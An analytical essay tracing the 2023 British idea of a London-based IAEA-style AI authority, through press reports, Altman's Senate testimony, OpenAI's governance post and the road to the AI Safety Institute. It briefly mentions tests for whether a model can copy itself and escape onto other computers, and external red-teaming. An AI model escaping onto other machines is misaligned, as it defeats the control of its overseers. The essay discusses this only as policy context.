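# Britain's 2023 idea of a London-based global AI regulator modelled on the IAEA

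## The nuclear agency and the calls in May 2023 for an AI equivalent

In late May and June 2023 British newspapers, citing unnamed sources, reported that Downing Street, the office of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, was considering a global authority for artificial intelligence. It would be based in London and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. No published design for the authority is known. Five months later Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By its close the country instead had a national institute that tests AI models, a voluntary testing agreement with AI companies, and a commission for an international scientific report. None of the three gives anyone a right to inspect laboratories. Officials may have floated a comparison that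 nobody meant to build on, or the government may have wanted such a body and given it up when it met resistance. To judge between these explanations, we need to know what an "IAEA for AI" would have been and who was asking for one that spring.

### The IAEA: a treaty, a board and inspectors

States created the IAEA by a treaty, its Statute, which opened for signature on 26 October 1956 and took effect on 29 July 1957, once eighteen states had ratified it. Those eighteen had to include at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined in the first year, but China did not join until 1984. The agency had 180 members by November 2024, according to its *List of Member States* (2024).

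The IAEA Statute tasks the agency with spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve any military purpose. Its General Conference meets every year and gives each member one vote, but most of the power lies with a Board of Governors, which had 35 members in 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The outgoing board fills some of the seats with the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the others by region. Most board decisions need a simple majority, so no single country can veto them. The staff answer only to the agency and must keep any industrial secrets they learn, which would matter a good deal to an AI company opening its models to outsiders.

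The IAEA's inspectors can work only where a state has received the agency's help or has asked for safeguards (the agency's system of declarations, measurements and inspections). Once such an arrangement exists, the Statute provides for access "at all times to all places and data" that the inspectors need. If they find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the board. The board then calls on the state to correct the breach, and must inform all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. It can also cut off assistance and ask for nuclear material back.

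The IAEA's own powers are roughly limited to inspecting sites with a state's consent and reporting what it found, or that the state kept it out. It has to leave punishment to others. On 9 September 2026 its board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. Inspectors had by then been without access to key Iranian sites since June 2025. Gauquelin and Zappei (2026), in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, described the move as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto sanctions. The word "regulator", often used for the British idea, therefore implies more power than the IAEA has.

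### Two other models: CERN and the IPCC

People who wanted international action on AI in 2023 reached for two further precedents, often in the same breath as the IAEA.

CERN, the European particle physics organisation in Geneva, is a shared laboratory and does not regulate physics research. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, European states collaborate in fundamental research, keep out of military work and make the results generally available. The original text, held in the British foreign ministry's treaty collection (FCDO, 1960), listed building an international laboratory for research on high-energy particles first in the programme. In an AI counterpart, governments would pool money, computers and researchers to build or study advanced systems.

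The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is even less like an inspectorate. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. Volunteer experts assess the published science for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Its assessments are meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" (IPCC factsheet, 2021), and governments can choose whether to use them in climate negotiations.

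*Senate Hearing 118-037*, the official record of a US Senate hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, shows how easily the three models were mixed together. In a single question about international bodies, Senator Chris Coons mentioned CERN and nuclear energy as a model, worried about proliferation, and then suggested the IPCC because it had given countries a common scientific baseline. He asked Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, who replied that global politics was not his specialty. In practice, the models differ greatly. An IPCC for AI needs experts and governments willing to receive their report, a CERN needs a great deal of money, and an IAEA needs states to accept foreign inspectors on their own territory, which is much harder to ask of them.

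### What Altman and OpenAI proposed

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was the most prominent advocate of the nuclear comparison, and he made it at that same Senate hearing. Asked for specific reforms, he first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers.

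Altman proposed a national agency first, but he also wanted something global and cited the UN's nuclear agency as the precedent, as the Associated Press' *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023) reported. He granted that the call sounded naive. He thought it workable because the largest models depend on scarce chips, and the United States has enough power over the companies in that supply chain to set standards other countries would have to live with. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) summed up his proposal as "a U.S. or global agency". The "or" is fair, because when Senator Lindsey Graham told him that a world organisation would never work without dealing with China, Altman answered that it did not necessarily have to be a world organisation, so long as some set of controls had global effect. American standards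 backed by American chips would meet that description, but they would be very different from the IAEA.

The witnesses also disagreed about whether an agency was needed at all. Marcus wanted one and compared it to the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before they go on sale. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought lawmakers should regulate particular uses of AI instead of creating an agency, with strict rules for the riskiest uses. She also thought existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. Coons objected that those regulators lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed. By then, the British government had taken a position close to Montgomery's.

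On 22 May, six days after the hearing, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out the international idea in a short post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Superintelligence was their term for a hypothetical AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence, which did not yet exist either. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that the world would "eventually need something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence.

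The four-sentence passage on the agency proposes that any AI effort above a certain threshold come under an international authority. The threshold might be based on capability or on resources such as compute, the processing power used to train a model. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit deployment, and set security requirements. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find efforts above the threshold. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. Under the proposal, the authority would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, and leave each country to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

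OpenAI did not want such an agency to oversee models below "a significant capability threshold", and it considered the risks of the systems of the day comparable to those of other internet technologies. By its own account, then, an IAEA for AI would have had nothing to inspect in May 2023. OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold, named no founding states and no seat, in London or elsewhere, and did not explain what would happen to a country that refused inspection. It also argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, partly because that would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. But an agency that had to find every large training effort in the world would need a fair amount of the same information.

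The post also suggested that governments might set up a joint project, more like CERN than the IAEA, that would include many of the current efforts. Alternatively, everyone might agree to limit how fast the most advanced systems improved each year. A reader in Downing Street could have drawn ideas for several different institutions from the post.

When Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, Fortune (2025) described his message as "worlds away" from that of 2023. He now urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked and not to make "a silly mistake". He may have been sincere in 2023, but the change suggests that a government building on the proposal could not have counted on its best-known sponsor for long.

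### Britain in the spring of 2023

Sunak's government had only just decided against an AI regulator at home. On 29 March it published a white paper, a statement of policy that may lead to legislation. It gave responsibility to existing bodies, such as the Health and Safety Executive and the Competition and Markets Authority, rather than "a new single regulator", according to the UK government's *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*. These bodies would apply five broad principles in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress. Ministers promised to avoid heavy-handed legislation and said only that they might introduce a law requiring regulators to consider the principles. The consultation was due to run until 21 June, so it was still open when the newspapers reported plans for a global authority.

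The Foundation Model Taskforce, the government's new team for advanced AI, was not a regulator either, and nothing in its plan involved inspecting companies. Ministers had first announced it in March, and on 24 April they gave it £100 million. Foundation models are large, general-purpose systems of the kind behind ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and spread the use of reliable AI through the economy. The brief included safety but gave more space to competitiveness. The team was modelled on the taskforce that had obtained Covid-19 vaccines.

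In May the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies that includes Britain, met in Hiroshima and agreed to start a ministerial process on advanced AI. On 24 May, two days after OpenAI's post, Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". They discussed voluntary measures by the companies and "possible avenues for international collaboration on AI safety and regulation". The government described Britain as well placed to lead the international discussion, and the company heads agreed to work with the taskforce.

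There was no mention of a new international body. Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) gave the same account of the talks and noted the March decision to divide oversight among existing regulators. The joint statement reaffirmed the white paper. Altman may well have pressed the IAEA comparison at the meeting, given what he had published two days earlier, but the public record does not show that he did.

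On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a brief statement calling for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority. Many AI scientists and company leaders signed it. Ministers cited the previous week's warning that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons when they announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June, in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Describing the threat in nuclear terms makes it easier to imagine a regulator modelled on the nuclear agency.

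Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, thought that such claims had "jolted" Sunak into action. On Inforrm, he called the danger unproven and the prime minister's change of heart opportunistic, since the March white paper was already out of step with the debate. The dates only partly support him, because Sunak and the company heads had mentioned existential threats in their joint statement six days before the Center published its own, and the G7 had taken up AI before that. The extinction warning probably added urgency to a shift that had already begun.

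### Timeline, May to November 2023

- 16 May: Altman tells the US Senate that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems, and cites the IAEA as a precedent for international control.
- 20 May: G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, call for international technical standards for AI.
- 22 May: OpenAI publishes its proposal for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence.
- 24 May: Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street.
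- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk.
- 31 May to 9 June: British newspapers report that Downing Street is considering a global AI authority in London.
- 7 June: The government announces an AI safety summit for the autumn, during Sunak's visit to Washington.
- Summer: Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, becomes chair of the taskforce, as announced in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.
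- July: The month in which Britain planned to convene the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI.
- 7 September: The government renames its team the Frontier AI Taskforce, as a minister reported to the UK Parliament; "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the time.
- Late October: Sunak announces that Britain will set up an AI Safety Institute.
- 30 October: G7 leaders announce guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI.
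- 1 November: The Bletchley summit opens, and governments including those of the United States and China endorse a joint declaration on AI risks.
- 2 November: Britain launches the AI Safety Institute as the summit closes.

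## What newspapers reported from unnamed sources, 31 May to 9 June 2023

In the first of these reports, on 31 May, the Guardian, citing officials, said Sunak would use his visit to Washington the following week to call for Britain to lead the coordination of global AI guidelines. Altman had by then published his call for an equivalent of the IAEA, and Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the House of Commons business committee, had urged Sunak to promote Britain as a possible host for it. But according to the Guardian's *UK should play leading role on global AI guidelines* (2023), British government sources thought that creating a new international organisation was "not a realistic option".

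Three days later The Times reported that Downing Street was considering such an organisation. Both papers relied on unnamed sources, so how much weight their reports deserve depends largely on who those sources were and how firmly they spoke.

### The reports in date order

Jones is the only named politician in this coverage who wanted Britain to host the new body. He was in opposition, and his committee could question ministers but not commit them to anything. But his proposal shows that the suggestion of London had a source outside the government. An official who mentioned it to a reporter that week may have been passing on a suggestion rather than revealing a plan.

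The Guardian's sources did want Britain to help coordinate the separate regulatory efforts of European, Asian and American countries. Officials believed that the British approach, built on broad principles, would be more popular abroad than the European Union's, which was to ban certain AI products such as facial recognition software. This was more or less the March white paper's approach applied internationally. It would have been hard to reconcile with a global inspectorate, since ministers had just declined to create a single AI regulator at home. The online version of The Guardian's article still included the denial, word for word, three months later.

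A much bolder report came out at about the same time, under a headline that began *Rishi to outline his vision for Britain to take the world lead*. According to a summary on the forum site GreaterWrong, Sunak wanted to launch a global AI watchdog and host an international summit, and would discuss both with President Joe Biden. The summary puts Altman's meeting with Sunak, which took place on 24 May, in the previous week, so the article probably dates from between 29 May and 4 June. The summary identifies neither the newspaper nor any source for the claim, so it is poor evidence of what Downing Street wanted.

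The best-known report appeared in The Times on Saturday 3 June. The Press Trust of India, a news agency, carried the story abroad and is credited on Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023). According to The Week's account of the story, a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA, was "among the ideas under consideration" in Downing Street. Plans were at an early stage, but the government could seek to recruit staff for it rapidly if Sunak pushed ahead.

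The Times quoted an unnamed minister and an unnamed government source. The minister said nowhere would suit "any new body" better than Britain, since so many of the leading companies were well established there. Someone who doubted that the body would ever exist could have made the same argument about location. The government source described Sunak as "very alive to the need for international alignment" on AI and did not mention an authority. The story's most striking claim therefore rests on the paper's own description of what Downing Street was considering, and the government source's quotation fits the Guardian's account just as well.

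By about 6 June, several ideas were circulating. Fox News relayed a Financial Times report that Sunak would propose a "CERN for AI", and a Politico report that he would suggest a summit in London for "like-minded" allies. Politico cited two Whitehall officials and one government adviser for the summit, the most specific sourcing in the coverage. Of these proposals, the government later announced the summit. Fox also wrote that Sunak "reportedly" hoped Biden would support Britain leading an IAEA equivalent, but gave no source.

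Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* also drew on the Financial Times, and described both the IAEA and CERN as inspirations for the government's plans. The unnamed Sunak ally quoted in the Financial Times had a different priority, "agreeing a joint approach and ensuring international alignment". Sajid Javid, a former chancellor, supported both models on the record. He wanted both a regulator and "ethical research backed by western governments", and thought that a CERN-type body would offer a very controlled environment for developing AI. His support shows that the idea had backing among senior Conservatives, though he was not speaking for Downing Street.

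On the eve of the visit, Katy Balls, in the Spectator article *Rishi's US charm offensive*, listed a joint conference with the United States, a global regulatory body and a "Cern for AI" as "some ideas on the table". Diana Villiers Negroponte of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, presented much the same items as a settled programme in *Sunak Meets with Biden*. She wrote that Sunak "will propose" a three-part "grand plan" consisting of a summit in London that autumn, a watchdog similar to the IAEA, and an international research body under the auspices of CERN. She cited no source for the plan and expected it to be warmly received. On 7 June the government announced only the summit, and tied its work to discussions in three existing forums: the G7, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy economies) and the Global Partnership on AI.

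The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported as Sunak arrived in the US that he wanted a future global AI regulator in London, "according to sources". Manila Bulletin's *UK PM in US to discuss tech, Ukraine with Biden* reprinted the story, and The Japan Times carried the same attribution. AFP also cited a television interview with Matt Clifford, a Downing Street adviser on AI, who thought national regulation would not be enough. Clifford was speaking on the record, but in the words AFP quoted he asked for regulation "on a global scale", which governments could attempt without a new organisation. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023), published the same day as the summit announcement, was vaguer, reporting without a source that Sunak "harbors hopes" of a global watchdog in London.

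On 9 June the columnist Andrew Orlowski, writing in UnHerd (2023), stated as fact that the prime minister's office sought to found a "nuclear-style" watchdog in London. He disliked the idea, and accused Britain, once a pioneer of computing, of wanting to be a "bureaucratic overlord". In the next day's print edition of the Guardian, *Sunak and Starmer race to update AI policy* (2023) described Sunak as lobbying Biden to put Britain at the centre of work on a global set of principles, which was roughly what the newspaper had told its readers on 31 May.

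| Date (2023) | Outlet | Source given for the claim | Claim about a global body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | The Guardian | Government sources | "Not a realistic option" |
| About 29 May to 4 June | Unidentified paper, *Rishi to outline his vision* | None in the summary | Sunak wants to launch one |
| 3 June | The Times, via The Week | A minister and a government source, neither of them quoted as backing a new body | Among the ideas under consideration |
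| About 6 June | Financial Times, via Information Age | An ally of Sunak, on alignment only | IAEA and CERN are inspirations |
| 6 June | The Spectator, Balls | None | One of several ideas on the table |
| About 6 June | Wilson Center | None | Sunak will propose one |
| 7 June | AFP, via Manila Bulletin | "Sources" | Sunak wants one in London |
| 7 June | Bloomberg | None | Sunak harbours hopes of one |
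| 9 June | UnHerd | None | Downing Street seeks to found one |
| 10 June | The Guardian | British officials, on Britain's suitability only | None; Sunak seeks global principles |

The evidence is weaker than the length of the table suggests. Only The Times and AFP cite any source for the claim that Downing Street or Sunak wanted such a body, and AFP's "sources" may have been the same people, or people who had read The Times. The reports supporting the claim could all come from one or two conversations.

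### How the wording hardened

The claim became firmer in some reprints of the same story. The Press Trust of India version said Sunak was "considering" a watchdog. Madhyamam's headline, *UK PM Rishi Sunak to set up global AI watchdog in London*, presented the plan as settled, although the article's first sentence said only that he was "likely to consider" it. The article later said the authority "will be modelled" on the IAEA, and it attributed a British minister's praise of London to "A British Prime Minister". A reader could easily have concluded that Sunak himself had made the case to The Times. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, still attributed the praise to a minister.

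AFP's own story changed in a similar way within about a day. The version published in South Africa, eNCA's *Sunak announces first AI summit, pitching UK role from US*, states that Sunak "is pitching for" a regulator in London and omits the words "according to sources". It gives no new evidence for the firmer wording. An editor may have cut the phrase to save space, but the change presents a claim from unnamed people as fact.

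On 12 June, after the Washington visit, Sunak told the London Tech Week conference that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", as quoted in Silicon UK's *PM: UK Can Be 'Home Of Global AI Safety Regulation'*. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reported this as a wish for Britain to be "home to a global AI regulator". A country can be the place where people negotiate and write regulation without housing a regulator, which is an organisation with staff and an address. Sunak probably meant his phrase to be broad, and reporters who had spent ten days reading about a watchdog took it to mean one.

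By July some journalists treated the plan as an idea that came from the press. In *Sunak lowers expectations for global AI regulation*, published in the New Statesman, Hayward (2023) contrasted Sunak's modest account of the summit with "suggestions in the media" of a powerful new agency. Hayward named the International Energy Agency as the model, not the IAEA.

### Rival officials, a trial balloon or eager reporters

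Reporters clearly exaggerated the idea, which explains why it later seemed to be a firm plan but not why it came up in the first place. The Times story was cautious, at least as the Press Trust of India relayed it, and a government minister had been willing to talk to the paper about where a new body should go.

The idea may have been a trial balloon, which a government floats through unnamed sources to see how people react and can disown if they react badly. The reports cluster in the days around the Washington visit, which fits this explanation. Headlines about a world authority in London would also have helped the government at home and abroad, whether or not anyone intended to build it. Balls described a calculation in government that work on AI could bring a "domestic win", because voters who feared for their livelihoods might reward the leader who looked best placed to handle the threat.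 Abroad, Britain had been absent when American and EU officials met in Sweden to discuss AI rules. Alliance News' *UK PM Sunak talks Ukraine with Biden, seeks to boost post-Brexit UK* (2023) presented the Washington visit as partly a chance to improve the country's "post-Brexit brand".

The order of events counts against this explanation. Officials had already told the Guardian on 31 May that a new organisation was unrealistic, and a coordinated operation would be unlikely to start by ruling out the idea it was about to float. The timing also counts against the theory that Downing Street tried the idea in The Times, heard the objections and retreated, since the denial came first. One minister or adviser could still have floated the idea without the others knowing, but that would tell us little about the government.

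Disagreement inside the government fits the contradiction better. Both the Guardian and Balls described a government quickly changing its mind, and Balls reported that people within it already considered the white paper out of date, two months after publication. Two officials could therefore have given opposite answers on the same day and both been honest. It probably goes too far to speak of rival groups, though, because no report describes two camps. The people in government whose views were reported mostly wanted the same thing: coordination in the Guardian, "international alignment" in The Times and a "joint approach" in the Financial Times. The minister who praised London came closest to dissenting, but was talking about where a body might go if there was one.

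Most likely, some people in government, including at least one minister, liked the idea of an AI authority in London and talked about it. The officials who briefed the Guardian had already considered and rejected a new organisation when the best-known story appeared. Newspapers and agencies then probably made the idea look more settled with each retelling. This account is inferred from a small number of briefings, and a cabinet paper or a memoir could prove it wrong.

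These briefings show that the idea was in circulation. The denial reported in the Guardian is further evidence, since sources would have had no reason to dismiss a new organisation unless somebody had raised it. But the briefings do not show that the idea was policy, because a "government source" may speak for the prime minister, for a department or only for themselves, and readers cannot tell which. A policy usually has a published paper, a budget or a minister willing to defend it on the record. The watchdog had none of these by 9 June, whereas the government's AI taskforce already had a budget.

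### What nobody specified

No newspaper reported how the authority would have been created. The IAEA was established by treaty. A London body could have been established the same way, or by a British statute or an informal agreement among governments, and each would have given it very different powers over a company in California or a laboratory in Beijing.

The watchdog's membership is just as unclear. Politico's sources wanted "like-minded" allies at the summit, and Javid spoke of western governments. Neither remark was about who would belong to the watchdog, but some of those involved may have pictured a body limited to friendly states, unlike the IAEA, which had both Cold War rivals as members.

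Reporters used "watchdog", "regulator" and "authority" interchangeably. None listed the body's powers, so it could have been meant to inspect companies, license models, set standards or only publish warnings. They did not say which AI systems it would cover, a question OpenAI's proposal had raised. They also gave no budget and did not say whether Britain, the member states or the companies would pay.

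The only practical detail in print was the remark in The Times about recruiting quickly. In The Week's version, the British government would do the recruiting. This suggests that the government had in mind an organisation it would control, unlike the IAEA, whose staff answer to no single government. Britain already had the beginnings of such an organisation in its taskforce.

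## What ministers and officials said in public, June to November 2023

Neither Sunak nor his ministers proposed an international AI agency in any of the government's main speeches and announcements between 7 June and the end of the Bletchley summit on 2 November. These statements are attributed and dated, so they show which positions the government was prepared to defend. They are much weaker evidence of the options it dropped in private. Ministers rarely announce that they have given up on an idea, so if an official text doesn't mention a global regulator, the government may never have wanted one or may have recently abandoned the idea. Changes in wording over the five months are more informative, because someone in government had to choose each change.

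### June: a summit, guardrails and a "geographical home"

The government announced the summit four days after the story in The Times. It said that countries, companies and researchers would "agree safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI", and that Sunak would press in Washington for allies and companies to develop an "international framework". A framework can be a treaty with an agency to enforce it or a list of principles that nobody enforces, so ministers could use the word without having chosen between the two. The announcement does not contain the words "regulator" or "regulation". The firmest description of what Sunak wanted was of an agreement rather than an organisation. It came from Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive quoted in the announcement, who called it a "multi-lateral agreement".

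Evaluation means testing what a model can do and what harm it could cause, which a small team can do if a company hands over the model. Monitoring continues over time and is closer to the IAEA's safeguards. Ministers kept talking about evaluation up to the Bletchley summit, but the word "monitor" does not appear in the summit objectives they published in September or in Sunak's two main speeches of the autumn.

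On 8 June Sunak and President Biden took questions at the White House. Laura Barrón-López of PBS NewsHour asked Sunak how regulating AI would be different from global efforts on climate change. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), he spoke of "guardrails" that the two countries wanted to discuss with others. He also pointed to COP, the annual UN climate conference, where governments work on cutting emissions and share research, and wanted the same urgency for AI. His answer did not mention inspectors. In his opening remarks he had said that Britain, having left the EU, now had "the freedom to regulate" technologies like AI "more quickly and flexibly". A global regulator with real powers would have reduced that freedom.

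Biden said that the United States was "looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall", and spoke of a proposal and "a group of nations". He added that he had no greater faith in any other country's ability to negotiate a way through. He was endorsing Britain as a convener, and did not mention an agency. The only specific measure he named was watermarks on everything that AI produces, which he introduced as an overstatement.

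Nobody asked about an agency at the press conference, so the lack of any mention of one proves less than it might seem to. Reporters from the Financial Times and The Times, which had both published stories about the idea in the previous few days, each had a question, but they asked about Ukraine, trade and industrial policy, and whether it was time for a British head of NATO.

The White House's *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023), the joint statement that the two governments issued the same day, is better evidence because officials on both sides presumably cleared its wording. The United States welcomed Sunak's summit and promised to attend "at a high level". Both governments welcomed existing work at the OECD, the UN, the G7 and several other bodies, and recognised "the need to go further". But the summit's task had become slightly weaker overnight, as participants who were going to "agree"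 safety measures in London's announcement would be "exploring" them in the joint statement.

Britain and the United States were willing to create new bodies, and in the same declaration they promised to set up a Strategic Technologies Investor Council within twelve months to bring investors together with national security experts. Some newspapers had predicted that Sunak would ask Biden to support an AI authority in London, but if he did, he got no written support for it.

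Four days later, in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak spoke of Britain as both the "intellectual home" and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The second phrase was the remark closest to the newspaper reports. It came directly after he announced the summit, which he again compared to COP. That comparison does not suit a permanent headquarters very well, because COP usually moves to a different country each year. Sunak did not name any organisation that would be based in Britain.

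The speech was more concrete about research than about global regulation, which in mid-June was still only an aspiration. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes, to help build better evaluations. Sunak presented this as part of the work of Britain's £100 million taskforce. The promise was voluntary, and "early or priority" did not commit the companies to hand over a model before releasing it.

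Two news outlets dropped different words from Sunak's phrase. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) left out "safety" and described him as positioning Britain as "a potential home of a global regulator". The article appeared at about five in the morning, before he had spoken, so the reporter had probably seen extracts from Downing Street and may have had some guidance on how to read them. UKTN's headline, *Sunak wants UK to be 'geographical home of global AI safety'*, kept "safety" and left out "regulation", and by November it had proved the more accurate of the two.

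Ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AI policy, gave plainer answers to Parliament in the same weeks. On 14 June Paul Scully was asked about the risks of new AI technologies and pointed to the "proportionate, collaborative approach" of the March white paper, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On 19 June Viscount Camrose wrote, in another answer reproduced there, that Britain was "actively promoting" its own regulatory model to other governments. Officials had, for example, presented the white paper to an OECD working party in Paris. If other countries copied the British model, Britain would become the intellectual home of AI regulation without having to host a global regulator.

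In the House of Lords on 26 June, Lord Harries of Pentregarth, who was outside the government and sat with no party, asked Camrose whether the IAEA was "one possible role model" for monitoring AI, as Parallel Parliament records. He was responding to an answer in which Camrose had committed the government to international discussions on "inclusive AI governance and interoperability". Interoperability means that different countries' rules can work alongside each other, which assumes that each country will keep its own.

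### July to September: from regulation to evaluation

As chair of the UN Security Council in July, Britain held the council's first formal meeting on AI on the 18th. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) called the meeting one of the signature events of the British presidency. The expected speakers were UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

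James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, had explained the purpose three weeks earlier in an interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023). He wanted a "serious discussion" of the opportunities and risks, and of how "inclusive international cooperation" could promote safe use. The headline again went further than the official's quoted answers, none of which include the phrase "global oversight".

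PassBlue also noted that Guterres had proposed a UN watchdog for AI. Britain could easily have supported a global agency that summer by backing his proposal or offering London as the seat. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, did neither in his speech, published as *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*. He called for "global governance", a wider term than Sunak's "regulation" because it can include standards, principles or regular meetings. His four principles were that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient, and he said that the British approach built on existing initiatives. He named eight of these, from the G20 to the International Telecommunication Union, but did not mention anything that they could not do. He probably would have done so if he had been preparing the case for a new body.

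On 4 September the UK government published objectives for the summit that narrowed its subject. In June the summit was to consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". The new objectives focused it on risks that the most powerful systems created or made significantly worse. This brought the agenda closer to OpenAI's proposal for an "IAEA for superintelligence", which would also not have covered ordinary systems.

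The other change was a move away from the idea of an agency. The five objectives were a shared understanding of the risks, a "forward process" for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, possible collaboration on research, and a showcase of AI's benefits. In June, evaluation had been among the measures that the summit was meant to agree, but it now came under research, as an area for "potential collaboration". The word "regulation" was again absent. Ministers did want to discuss how to support "national and international frameworks", which kept the June phrase but made it plural and put national frameworks first.

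Later that month, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) left wider risks to existing international processes and each country's domestic policy. Officials wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative", and they welcomed voluntary measures "on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology improved. The word "interim" allowed for something stronger later, which they did not describe.

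Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, came closer than anyone else that autumn to announcing a new institution with an international role. On 22 September, he told the UN General Assembly that he hoped the Frontier AI Taskforce would become "a permanent institutional structure, with an international offer" (*Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, 2023). The taskforce was British, and other countries could decline its offer. Dowden wanted it to do external red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave. He also thought it important to build this capacity "in liberal, democratic countries", which rules out a body with China on its board.

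Dowden went further on regulation than the government later did. He argued that leaders had usually regulated new technologies after the event, but that this time regulation had to develop alongside the technology. He complained that global regulation was already falling behind, and admitted that governments might not yet know in which forums to settle such questions. The deputy prime minister would hardly have admitted this at the UN if the cabinet had agreed on a London authority. His remarks also suggest that the government had not ruled out international rules altogether.

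### October: an institute, but whose?

A draft agenda for the summit, made public in early October, named an "AI Safety Institute". According to London Loves Tech's *Downing Street ponders creating 'AI Safety Institute'* (2023), the institute would allow national security scrutiny of frontier models and give world leaders a way to collaborate. They were likely to discuss it on the summit's last day. Politico, citing five people familiar with the plans, reported that Sunak would present a roadmap for the institute to "like-minded countries" and company executives, and that the institute could grow out of the British taskforce.

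The draft is the clearest sign that some kind of shared institution was still under discussion in the autumn. The institution would have been weaker than the IAEA, because it would have helped governments examine models but had no reported power to demand access to them. The people talking to reporters seem not to have known or agreed whether Britain would own it and lend its services, or share control with allies.

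Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, had already written in a post on 3 October that the aim was "not about setting up a single new international institution". This is the most direct public denial of the period. His careful wording excludes an IAEA for AI but leaves room for new national institutes, for cooperation between them, and for more work by existing organisations. London Loves Tech also reported that the prime minister's representative had not seemed confident about such an institute the week before.

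Clifford's post was compatible with his call in June for regulation "on a global scale", but its emphasis was very different. One reason may have been the American plan for an AI safety institute, which the United States announced on 1 November. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reports that a British official said after the announcement that Washington had told Britain of the plan months before. If that is right, Clifford may well have known in early October that Britain's closest ally would be testing models for itself. The public statements of the summer gave no sign of this, and there may have been other such conversations that were not disclosed.

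The draft communiqué was just as modest. It called for AI that was "human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible" (Milligan and Deutsch, Bloomberg, 19 October 2023), which governments could endorse without agreeing to inspections.

On 26 October, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) at the Royal Society in London, Sunak announced "the world's first AI Safety Institute – right here in the UK". It would examine, evaluate and test new types of AI, and Britain would make its work available to the world. Sunak still wanted Britain to be the base, as he had in June, but for a national laboratory instead of global regulation.

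Sunak's case for the institute was also a case against an international agency, though he probably didn't mean it to be. Only the companies were testing their models, and he did not want them "marking their own homework", an argument that could also support independent inspectors from anywhere. But he also said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe. On that view, an international body could do little more than share findings. A government that held this view might still join an AI equivalent of the IAEA, as many do for nuclear power, but it would need to explain why AI secrets were safe with foreign inspectors.

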